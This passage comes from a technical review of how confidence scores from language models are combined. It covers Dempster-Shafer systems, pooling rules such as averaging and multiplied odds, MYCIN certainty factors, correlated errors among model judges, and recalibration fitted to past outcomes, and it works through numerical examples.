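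Suppose 70% of the replies to the positive questions support the claim, 10% refute it and 20% are neutral, and the reversed replies to the negated questions have the same shares. Without discounting, Dempster's rule gives 0.90 for support, 0.06 for refutation and 0.05 for ignorance. The paper, the claim and the model are the same in both groups, so the second group mostly shows that the model is consistent. Yet the rule counts it as independent evidence and reduces ignorance from 0.20 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues report that CIBER outperforms conventional retrieval systems. This is evidence that its verdicts are useful, but not evidence about the masses, because a verdict depends only on which mass is largest.

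Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRank*, calculate ignorance with a formula instead. Their system estimates how reliable each position is in a list of recommendations from a language model. It takes three signals from one run of the model: how clearly each item fits the user's history better than the next item does, how concentrated the model's attention is, and how much the top token probability changes from one position to the next. For a list of M positions, it computes

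belief in a position = e / S, ignorance = M / S,

where e is the signal at that position and S is the sum of all the signals plus M.

This formula makes sense if e counts observations. With 10 possible outcomes and 90 observations, ignorance is 10/100, or 0.1. But attention concentration is a number between 0 and 1, not a count. If it is 0.5 at each of 10 positions, ignorance is 10/15, or 0.67. Expressed in percent, the same values would give 10/510, or 0.02. The amount of ignorance therefore depends on the units, and on a 0-to-1 scale it can never fall below 0.5. The formula also lowers the mass at other positions when the mass at one position rises, although a list can be reliable at several positions at once.

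Another problem with EviRank is that its published formula for fusing signals doesn't guarantee that the combined masses sum to 1, although Yan and colleagues state that they do. If two signals each put 0.5 on the same position and 0.5 on ignorance, the combined masses total 0.875. These problems need not hurt the recommendations, because a later step fits a curve that turns the masses into ranking weights. Yan and colleagues also say that the final numbers are not calibrated probabilities in the classical sense. But the problems do make the masses unsuitable for reuse in another Dempster-Shafer system.

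*INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes the most careful of these systems, which answers medical and legal questions by reading reference documents and asking the user for missing facts. For each passage, a language model decides which answers the passage supports and divides the mass among single answers, pairs of answers and the full set. Any mass it doesn't allocate goes to the full set. This defines what the remainder means and so removes the ambiguity between 0.79 and 0.50. InfoGatherer also avoids Zadeh's result, because it uses Ronald Yager's rule, which adds conflicting mass to ignorance instead of discarding it. In the example with three diagnoses, this would leave 0.9999 as ignorance and 0.0001 on the tumor.

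The researchers compared InfoGatherer with a version that extracts ordinary probabilities from the same documents and assumes equal probabilities when it can't find any. These are the shares of questions each version got right.

| Model and subject | Probabilities | Belief masses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, law | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, law | 57.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, medicine | 67.5% | 69.3% |
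| Qwen3 32B, medicine | 64.2% | 68.1% |

The version with masses also asked the user slightly fewer questions in all four cases. This is the best evidence here that asking a model for masses can help. The legal test has only 211 questions, so the 5.2-point difference for GPT-5 nano is about 11 questions, but the direction is the same throughout. The comparison doesn't establish that a mass of 0.6 has the meaning it has in the theory. The model still writes the numbers on request, and some of the gain may come from not having to invent a probability when a passage contains none.

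InfoGatherer still assumes independence, because Yager's rule also multiplies masses. Two passages that each assign 0.6 to an answer produce a belief of 0.84, even if one textbook copied from the other. *GSAR* (2026), which presents a method for detecting unsupported claims in the output of teams of models, uses a simpler weighted score instead of full Dempster-Shafer combination, because tool outputs from one investigation are not independent and modeling their dependence would take too much computation. CIBER's questions and EviRank's signals seem even less independent than tool outputs, since all of CIBER's answers concern one paper and all of EviRank's signals come from one run of a model.

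### Models built to express ignorance

Mubashar and colleagues changed the model itself so that it outputs beliefs instead of probabilities. In their example, a model completing "Joe likes to play" assigns "baseball" and "basketball" a probability of 0.5 each. That could mean both words fit equally well, or that only one is right and the model lacks the information to determine which. A belief function can distinguish the two cases by putting a mass of 0.5 on each word in the first case and all the mass on the pair in the second.

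A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has far too many subsets to score each. Mubashar and colleagues therefore grouped similar tokens into 8,000 sets and trained the model to give a belief for each token and each set. The training target for a set was 1 if it contained the next token and 0 otherwise. Training also penalized negative masses and masses that summed to more than 1. If violations remained, a later step reset negative masses to zero and put any missing mass on the set of all tokens.

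The new models answered more questions correctly than standard versions trained on the same data. On OpenBookQA, a science test, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama 2, from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral and from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2. The evidence that the masses measure ignorance is weaker. Swapping in the wrong question on CoQA, a reading test, raised the average gap between a token's upper and lower probability from 0.13 to 0.28, but swapping the answer options on OpenBookQA raised it only from 0.00 to 0.02. The standard model's uncertainty also rose on both tests.

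The training target gives a reason to doubt that the scores can serve as belief masses. Suppose "baseball" is the next word in 30% of similar contexts and "basketball" in another 30%. The loss is lowest when the model gives 0.3 to each word and 0.6 to the pair, which leaves no mass for the pair itself. A perfectly trained model would therefore output ordinary probabilities and express no ignorance. In practice, the mass on larger sets comes from imperfect training. It may well be larger where training data are scarce, but the training target doesn't ensure this.

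Another approach keeps several probability distributions and reports the range between them. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned five adapters (small sets of extra weights) on one model, varying their size, learning rate and sample of training data. An answer's lower probability is the lowest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. If Paris ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 and Lyon from 0.1 to 0.3, the system answers Paris. If the ranges overlap, it returns both.

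With Gemma 2 9B on CoQA, this rule committed on 47.6% of questions when the model had the right passage and on 3.6% when it had the wrong one. The ranges respond to missing evidence, as a measure of ignorance should. They help less when used only to rank answers. When each method answered the 80% of CoQA questions it was most confident about, the system was right on 85.0% and a plain average of the same adapters was right on 84.5%.

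Agreement among adapters can also be misleading. All five start from the same model and are trained on the same data, so they could all repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and the range would be narrow but wrong. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five adapters cover only some of the plausible ways to fine-tune a model.

A designer can't always use these ranges in Dempster's rule either, because some sets of probability distributions don't correspond to any belief function. Suppose three adapters each split their probability evenly between two of three answers, and each leaves out a different answer. The lower probability is 0 for every single answer and 0.5 for every pair. Each of the three pairs would then need a mass of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, but belief masses must sum to 1.

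This problem can't arise on a yes/no question, because any range translates into masses. A range from 0.6 to 0.9 means 0.6 for "true", 0.1 for "false" and 0.3 for ignorance. Manchingal and colleagues mention work by Yang and colleagues that prompts models for a lower and an upper probability. This could supply such ranges without access to a model's internals. The two numbers separate disbelief from ignorance, but the designer still has to check them against outcomes. If a model gives many claims the range 0.6 to 0.9, between 60% and 90% of them should be true. For the adapters on multiple-choice tests, the observed accuracy was within the predicted range in 24 of 30 groups of answers. A model that always answered "0 to 1" would pass this check every time, so the designer also has to measure how narrow the ranges are.

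## What pooling rules assume and what happens when the assumptions fail

Most systems put scores directly into a pooling rule, a formula that combines several scores for one claim into one, without converting them into belief masses. Tammet and colleagues worked out when each of the common rules is exactly right by building an artificial world for it, deriving the true probability in that world and checking the formula against simulated frequencies.

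### Five rules and the situations they fit

The table shows five of these rules applied to the earlier scores of 0.3 and 0.8. In the formulas, p and q are the two scores, and odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1+o).

| Rule | Formula | What the inputs must be | Result for 0.3 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (p + q) / 2 | Probabilities of the claim in two equally likely cases | 0.55 |
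| Geometric pool | Odds = square root of (odds of p × odds of q) | Probabilities based on the same evidence, or with log-odds twice as large as they should be | 0.57 |
| Multiplied odds | Odds = odds of p × odds of q | Probabilities based on independent evidence and an even prior | 0.63 |
| MYCIN's rule for conflicting evidence | (a − b) / (1 − b) | Strength of the evidence for (a) and against (b), with a larger than b | 0.71 |
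| Probabilistic sum | p + q − pq | Probabilities of two independent events | 0.86 |

Averaging fits questions with more than one possible meaning. A question about Cambridge could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a probability of 0.3 for the first and 0.8 for the second, and users mean each equally often, its overall probability is 0.55. If 70% of users mean the English city, the correct probability is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. An average is never above the highest score, so it is too low when two models have found separate evidence for the same claim.

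Multiplying odds is suitable when models have separate evidence, for instance when one sees an image and another sees the accompanying text. A probability of 0.3 has odds of 3 to 7 and a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so the product is 12 to 7, or a probability of about 0.63. This result is exact only if both models are calibrated, start from the same prior, and have evidence that is independent once we know whether the claim is true.

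If the prior isn't even, multiplying the odds from two scores counts it twice, so the product should be divided by the prior odds once. With a prior of 0.3 and scores of 0.3 and 0.8, the product is 12/7. Dividing it by the prior odds of 3/7 gives 4, or a probability of 0.80. This equals the second model's score because the first model's evidence didn't move its score from the prior. With more than two scores, the product is divided by the prior odds once for every score after the first.

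The geometric pool adds the two log-odds and halves the sum. It is exact if both models judged the same evidence, since two scores of 0.8 then stay at 0.8. Two models that drew the right conclusion from the same evidence and prior would agree, so they couldn't report 0.3 and 0.8. The rule is also exact if the models have independent evidence but each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies, because halving the sum removes the exaggeration. Such a model reports odds of 16 to 1 when its evidence supports 4 to 1.

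The probabilistic sum gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, not the probability of a single claim that two models have judged. Suppose a system generates two programs that pass a test with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so at least one passes with probability 0.86. If the weaker program passes only when the stronger one does, that probability is 0.8.

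### Certainty factors

The fourth rule in the table comes from MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend treatments for infections. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, most of which had a certainty factor from −1 to 1. MYCIN combined two factors in favor of a conclusion by the probabilistic sum, and a supporting and an opposing factor by the formula in the table.

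The formula gives 0.71 when 0.3 is the strength of the evidence against the claim. If both numbers are instead scores on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, 0.8 becomes support of 0.6 and 0.3 becomes opposition of 0.4. The formula then gives 0.33, which is 0.67 on the original scale.

Tammet and colleagues found a situation in which MYCIN's formula is exact. Suppose a search has a 0.8 chance of finding at least one citation that supports a claim, and a critic has a 0.3 chance of refuting at least one of the citations found. If citations turn up at random and the critic judges each one separately, the numbers of refuted and surviving citations are independent. The 0.2 chance of finding no citations then equals the 0.7 chance that none are refuted times the chance that none survive. The chance that none survive is therefore 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29, and the chance that at least one survives is 0.71, which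 matches MYCIN's formula. If the evidence against the claim instead comes from an unrelated search, and any of it cancels the support, the chance that support survives is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Both results are probabilities that support survives, not that the claim is true.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013; first published in 1986) emphasizes that a certainty factor measures a change in belief, not a level of belief. Under the original definition, the result depended on the order of the evidence. Starting from a probability of 0.4, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 gives 0.41, while the reverse order gives 0.76. Heckerman showed that certainty factors can be interpreted consistently as functions of the likelihood ratio. This interpretation requires the pieces of evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false,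 the same condition that multiplying odds requires. MYCIN's formula for chains of rules, where one conclusion serves as evidence for the next, has no probabilistic interpretation.

Language models usually give levels of belief, so a designer who uses their scores as certainty factors can get the direction of the evidence wrong. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a model that has read a patient's test results gives a probability of 0.3 that the patient has it. The results have multiplied the odds by about 42, so they are strong evidence for the disease. But if the 0.3 is treated as a certainty factor on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, it counts as evidence against the disease.

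### The cost of overconfidence

Suppose two models with independent evidence and an even prior both give an answer a score of 0.95. Each score implies odds of 19 to 1, so multiplying them gives 361 to 1, or a probability of 0.997. But if answers with that score are right 85% of the time, as GPT-5.2's were, the odds for each should be only 5.67 to 1, and the correct product is about 32 to 1, or 0.970. The pooled score therefore implies a 0.28% chance of error when the real chance is 3.0%, about eleven times as high. Each model alone understates its chance of error by a factor of three, at 5% instead of 15%. A third such score would raise the pooled understatement to a factor of about 37.

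Averaging does better in this example, even though it is the wrong rule. It gives 0.95, an error chance of 5%, which is much closer to 3.0%. The average is too low because it ignores the agreement between two independent sources, but the scores themselves are too high, so the two errors partly cancel. This may be one reason simple averages of model scores often compare well with more principled formulas. The cancellation is luck, though, and the average becomes less accurate as independent sources are added. With five such sources, the correct error chance is below 0.02%, but the average still gives 5%.

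A score of exactly 1 has infinite odds, so no other evidence can reduce it. If one model gives a claim 1 and nine others give it 0.01, the multiplied odds and the geometric pool both return 1, whereas the average is 0.11. If another model gives the claim 0, both formulas become 0/0, which is undefined. Some software returns 0.5 in that case, but Tammet and colleagues point out that this is a convention and not part of the rule.

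Gemini 3.1 Pro scored many answers at 100. Without a cap on the scores, no other model would influence the pooled scores for those answers unless it gave a score of 0.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying odds also assumes that each score adds evidence the others lack. That assumption fails when one model is given another's answer and repeats it. It can also fail when the models answer separately, if both learned the same mistake from shared training data.

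This problem arises when one model's mistake makes another's more likely. Agreement alone is not a sign of it, since two accurate models will agree most of the time. Several groups measured this dependence in 2025 and 2026 and found that models share many of their errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. Five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, made up ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

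n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For the ten judges it gives 3.5. This figure describes how much the judges' average error rate would vary. It does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate judges, right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each right 92% of the time with that correlation, both are wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. When they agree, they are wrong 5.1% of the time, so the second judge's agreement lowers the error rate from 8% by about a third. Multiplying the odds would give an error rate of 0.75%, a reduction of about nine-tenths.

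In this study, leading models from different companies had errors about as correlated as those from a single company. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Leading models and small open ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07, and adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the open judges were much less accurate, so a majority vote of the mixed group was right on only 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone.

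*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, but reported that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more errors than others. The two studies may not conflict, because Hossain and colleagues compared only six leading models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. Together, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted under independence. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted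 accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

Some of the 51 shared errors may come from debatable labels, since the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But models also fail together on factual questions, where debatable labels can't explain as much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

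The highest published error correlation requires the most caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the error is the forecast minus the outcome, some of the correlation between models is unavoidable, because the same unpredictable outcome affects every forecaster's error. For example, two forecasters who independently give every coin toss a probability of 0.5 have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, provided the human figures come from questions that are similarly hard to predict.

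### A discount for models that debate

When two models debate, the same evidence enters both confidence scores almost by design. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) studied 30 combinations, each consisting of two models and a dataset. They used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that included answering science questions, answering yes/no reading questions and recognizing hate speech.

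Each model first answers alone, with an explanation and a confidence score. It then reads the other model's explanation and answers again. The system keeps a model's second answer only if the model's confidence rose by more than a fitted threshold. If the two final answers agree, the system adds their log-odds. If they differ, it chooses the answer with the higher score and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a combined score of 0.86 when the answers agree and 0.73 when they don't.

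Elahi and colleagues calibrated each model's scores on separate data before pooling them. The pooled scores were still overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.100 for token scores and 0.112 for verbalized scores. To correct this, they multiplied the pooled log-odds by a single discount, also fitted on separate data. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At the median, two scores of 0.8 pool to 0.86 instead of 0.94.

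The discount reduced the calibration error to 0.055 for token scores and 0.063 for verbalized scores. It left the ranking of the answers almost unchanged, because multiplying every log-odds value by the same positive number preserves their order. Double counting in this experiment therefore made the scores less well calibrated without harming their ranking of the answers.

The repair was incomplete. When the system reported one model's calibrated score after the debate instead of pooling, the average calibration error for token scores was about 0.03. Pooling still gave a better Brier score (0.206 against 0.221), even though its main assumption was false, because the pooled scores separated right answers from wrong ones more effectively.

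The median discount of 0.65 also reflects more than shared evidence, and one fitted number can't separate the causes. A discount of 1 is right for independent evidence and 0.5 for two copies of the same evidence, so 0.65 suggests that the models mostly repeat each other. But the pooling formula doesn't correct for the prior. Most of these models were right more than half the time, so adding their log-odds counts their general accuracy twice, and the fitted discount also compensates for that. Keeping a second answer only when confidence rises may also affect the discount by favoring answers whose scores are too high.

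### Why one discount can't fix partial sharing

Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that shared one observation and each had one of their own. Even with the best discount, 0.6, the pooled probabilities were clearly worse than the correct ones.

Suppose two sources share an observation that favors a claim by 4 to 1, and each also has a private observation that favors it by 3 to 1. Each source reports odds of 12 to 1. Multiplying the two reports gives 144 to 1, which counts the shared observation twice. The correct odds are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 to 1, or about 144 raised to the power 0.72, so the right discount exponent here is 0.72.

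Now suppose that the shared observation still favors the claim by 4 to 1, but both private observations count against it by 3 to 1. Each source reports odds of 4 to 3, or a probability of 0.57. The correct odds are 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. Because both scores are above 0.5, no positive discount can bring the pooled probability below 0.5. To get 0.31, the system needs the sources' observations, or at least how much of each score came from the shared observation.

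That information is sometimes available. If two models read overlapping sets of retrieved documents, the system can record which documents each model saw. Developers rarely have such a record for overlapping training data, so a discount fitted to past outcomes may be the best they can do.

### Many conditions in one query

Probabilistic logic combines scores for different claims, so errors can grow with the number of claims in a query. In OrLog, for example, ProbLog treats the scores as probabilities and multiplies them when conditions are joined by "and". Hoveyda and colleagues call these scores plausibility estimates and describe them as "calibrated degrees of support", but the method has no calibration step.

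Suppose a query has five conditions and a candidate scores 0.95 on each. The product is 0.77. If each condition really has a probability of 0.80, the product is 0.33. An error of 0.15 in each score becomes an error of 0.44 in the product. With ten conditions, the system would report 0.60 when the correct answer is 0.11.

Queries with "or" have the opposite problem. If a system gives each of five components a 0.05 probability of failure when the true figure is 0.20, it puts the chance of at least one failure at 23% instead of 67%. Scores that are too close to 0 or 1 therefore overstate the chance that every requirement on a list will be met and understate the chance that at least one danger on a list will occur.

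Dependence between conditions can make their joint probability higher or lower than the product of their individual probabilities. One of OrLog's example queries is for parody comedy books that are not fantasy. Nearly every parody is a comedy, so if a book has a probability of 0.8 of being a comedy and 0.7 of being a parody, the probability that it is both is close to 0.7, but multiplying gives 0.56. If the dependence is unknown, the probability that five conditions all hold, when each has a probability of 0.80, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80.

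ProbLog handles one form of dependence correctly, because it treats a condition that appears twice in a query as one condition. Tammet and colleagues show how much this matters with an example of three arguments for one conclusion. Each argument needs three pieces of evidence, and each piece is valid with probability 0.85. The first argument shares one piece with the second, and the second shares another with the third. The chance that at least one argument holds is 0.90. A system that pools the arguments two at a time, and keeps only a number for each result, gets 0.83. But ProbLog can't detect that two differently worded conditions, such as "comedy" and "parody", overlap in meaning, so someone has to add that relationship to the program.

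OrLog's search results suggest that it benefits more from correct logic than from accurate probabilities. When the model could read descriptions of the candidates, OrLog gained little or nothing over direct judgment on queries that only used "and". Its largest gains were on queries with "or", which the models tended to misread as "and" when they judged the whole query themselves. The gains also depended on which model supplied the scores. With Qwen 2.5 7B, OrLog put a correct result first for 30.3% of queries, compared with 27.1% for direct judgment. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 16.0% and 26.0%. Since the logic was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the scores.

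### Whether the exact numbers matter

The differences between pooling rules matter little if the final decision is the same. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two scores strictly between 0 and 1, the average, the geometric pool, the multiplied odds and MYCIN's rule on a scale where 0.5 is neutral all exceed 0.5 exactly when the scores sum to more than 1. Scores of 0.3 and 0.8 sum to 1.1, so all four rules accept the claim. A benchmark that counts only correct yes/no decisions at this threshold will therefore rate the four rules equally.

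The proof covers only two scores. With three scores of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.46, but multiplying the odds gives 0.86. The proof also shows only that the rules agree, not that they are correct. Suppose 80% of claims of a certain type are true, and two models with independent evidence each give one such claim a score of 0.6. All four rules accept it. But each model's evidence lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, so it counts against the claim. With the prior correction, the claim's probability is 0.36.

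The best-known experiment in favor of rough numbers is a 1979 test of MYCIN by William Clancey and Greg Cooper. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the system, reports the results. MYCIN stored certainty factors on a scale with 1,000 steps. Clancey and Cooper rounded the factors in its rules to coarser scales and reran ten cases of suspected meningitis. With two steps, every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1.

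| Steps on the scale | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The treatment advice was robust. Even on the coarsest scale, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. But the diagnoses behind the advice changed in nine of the ten cases.

The chapter's explanations for the stability don't apply to most systems that pool model scores. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and most conclusions had only one supporting rule, so the program seldom had to combine factors. One drug also works against many organisms, so a wrong list of organisms can still lead to the right treatment. UT Austin's *Sensitivity Analysis* course notes add that MYCIN "plays it safe" by treating every organism with a certainty factor above 0.2. A system that has to name a single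 best answer can't cover several possibilities in this way.

Rounding is also a mild error, because it moves some numbers up and others down. Language models' overconfidence mostly moves numbers in one direction, so the errors accumulate instead of canceling. Clancey and Cooper also varied only the numbers, not the formula that combines them.

The choice of formula could change which conclusions MYCIN kept. MYCIN originally subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the support to 0.999, and one opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199. That was just below the cut-off of 0.2, so the program dropped the conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led to incorrect inferences. The developers replaced the formula with the one in the table above, which gives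 0.99 for the same evidence.

### Other thresholds, unequal costs and long chains

A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two possible mistakes cost the same. If a human review costs a fifth as much as releasing a faulty answer, the system should request one whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.2. Suppose two models with independent evidence and an even prior each give a fault probability of 0.3. Averaging gives 0.3 and triggers a review. Multiplying the odds gives the correct probability, 0.16, so on average the review costs more than it saves. In a simulation with these costs and independent evidence, Tammet and colleagues found that averaging led to about 10% more avoidable expense than multiplying the odds. With a threshold of 0.5, the expense was the same for both rules.

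Overconfidence does more harm when mistakes are serious. Suppose the loss from a wrong answer is 100 times the loss from running a check, so that checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1%. Multiplying the odds for the two scores of 0.95 gives an error chance of 0.28%, so the system releases the answer unchecked. The true error chance is 3.0%, so the expected loss from releasing the answer is three times the loss from checking it. The system makes this mistake most often on the answers it rates highest, which are the ones a designer would most like to leave unchecked.

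Betting is another way to measure the harm from using the wrong rule, because it rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct decisions. Tammet and colleagues simulated a bettor who repeatedly divides all her money between "true" and "false" in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. When the sources had independent evidence, a bettor who averaged their scores would have about 1/478 as much money after 100 bets as one who multiplied the odds. When the scores belonged to two readings of an ambiguous question, averaging would have increased the bettor's money about 64-fold, while multiplying the odds would have lost about 82% of it. Neither rule is a safe default for a designer who doesn't know where the scores came from.

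In long chains, exact numbers can matter even at a threshold of 0.5. The five conditions that each score 0.95 multiply to 0.77, so the system accepts a candidate whose true probability is 0.33. Small errors also matter when the result is near a cut-off. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a chain of three rules with factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.196. A program with MYCIN's cut-off of 0.2 would stop following that chain, but would continue if the first factor were 0.41.

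## Whether correction makes the scores usable

Most of these pooling errors come from putting raw scores into a fixed formula. A designer with a record of past questions, scores and outcomes can instead fit the formula to that record, so that the data determine how much weight each score gets. This is the best argument for using the scores, because it works even if they aren't calibrated, as long as their relation to outcomes is stable. For example, if a model is right less often when it gives a score of 0.9 than when it gives 0.2, the fitted formula can give that model a negative weight and still make some use of its scores.

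### Fitting the pooling rule to past outcomes

Early work on crowds of models used fixed rules to combine forecasts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. Two studies from 2026 instead fitted the rule to data and tested it on held-out questions.

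In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models. The models in each group had all answered the same set of more than 1,000 yes/no questions. The study used two rules to combine a pair's forecasts. One adds the two models' weighted probabilities, w₁p + w₂q, and caps the result at 1. The weights can't be negative, but they don't have to sum to 1. The other rule adds weighted log-odds. They fitted the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half. In each group, they compared the model with the lowest Brier score on the test questions against every pair of the other models, which gave 1,121 pairs across the groups.

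| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that did so | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Plain average | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Fitted weights on log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Average log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The group counts make pooling look better than it is, because Peng and colleagues picked the best of about 70 pairs per group after seeing the test results. A designer who has to choose a pair beforehand should expect something closer to the 28.1%. But for someone who already has two models, fitting the weights almost always gave a result at least as good as either model alone. Larger pools added little. The best rule succeeded in 12 groups when it pooled three models and in 11 when it pooled four or five.

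One pair of models suggests that the gain comes from low weights correcting a bias toward "yes". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, in a group with more than 4,000 shared questions, the fitted weights on the probabilities were 0.52 and 0.14. If both models give 0.9, the rule returns 0.60, and if both give 0.5, it returns 0.33. The pair's Brier score was 0.148, compared with 0.177 for the group's best single model, Claude 3 Opus. Pooling the log-odds of the same two models improved the score less, to 0.170. That rule returns 0.5 whenever both models give 0.5, whatever the weights, so it can't correct a shared bias toward "yes". For a newer pair, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the weights on the probabilities summed to 1.03, so the bias may be shrinking.

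Some of the benefit of fitting may therefore not come from combining models. To check this, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest raw model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched or beat the best pair in only 2, so combining models does add something. However, they did not recalibrate the strongest model, and a designer would want to know how often a pair would still beat it if it were recalibrated too.

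### A test on questions the models had not seen

Douven asked 15 models for the probability of 254 statements from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. The outcome of an old question may be in a model's training data, so Douven set aside 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every model's training cutoff. Douven used the other 160 to fit a logistic regression and a small neural network, each of which took all 15 scores as input.

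Excluding questions that resolved before the models' training cutoffs changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44.2% of those that resolved later. The averaged forecasts of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than those of ten large commercial models on the original 208 questions, but 8.9% higher on the 94 that remained after the exclusion.

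| Method, on the 94 clean questions | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 15 models | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |

Both fitted methods had lower Brier scores than every individual model and every fixed rule. But always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, better than the neural network and nearly as good as the logistic regression. Much of the improvement over the plain average could therefore come from pulling overconfident scores toward the middle. The AUROC figures suggest that fitting also improved the ranking of the statements, since the plain average ranked them no better than chance. With 94 questions, an AUROC of 0.633 has a standard error of about 0.06, so this evidence is encouraging but limited.

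Douven attributes the gain to diversity, meaning that the models make different errors. The size of a model's weight in the regression correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors, and hardly at all with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights. I would not rely heavily on this explanation, because 160 questions are few for estimating 15 weights on related inputs, and a correlation of 0.48 across 15 models could be chance.

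Douven also searched for short formulas that approximate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracted Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and treated the difference as log-odds. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions. A higher probability from Haiku therefore lowers the pooled probability. This is a legitimate way to use two instrument readings, though nobody would combine two experts' beliefs this way. The formula's output also always stays between 0.27 and 0.73, which protects it from overconfidence.

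Douven's study provides better evidence for the stability assumption than Peng and colleagues' study does. Peng and colleagues split their questions at random, so the test questions came from the same period as the training questions. Douven's weights came from older questions, some of whose answers the models had probably seen, and still helped on newer ones. The inputs remain weak, however. On the 208 questions, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, while the market's prices in August 2025, the latest training cutoff, had a score of 0.132.

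### Recalibrating one score at a time

A designer who has only one model, or who wants to keep a particular pooling formula, can correct each score separately in four steps.

1. Collect scored answers and find out which were right.
2. Convert each score to log-odds.
3. Choose a curve from old log-odds to new ones, and set its parameters so that the recorded outcomes become as probable as possible.
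4. Convert the results back to probabilities and test them on answers that had no part in the fit.

The usual curves have one to three parameters. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, T, just as the sampling temperature divides a model's raw token scores. Platt scaling, which Peng and colleagues used, multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b. Beta calibration sets the new log-odds to a ln(p) − b ln(1−p) + c, which lets the curve bend differently near 0 and near 1. When a equals b, it reduces to Platt scaling.

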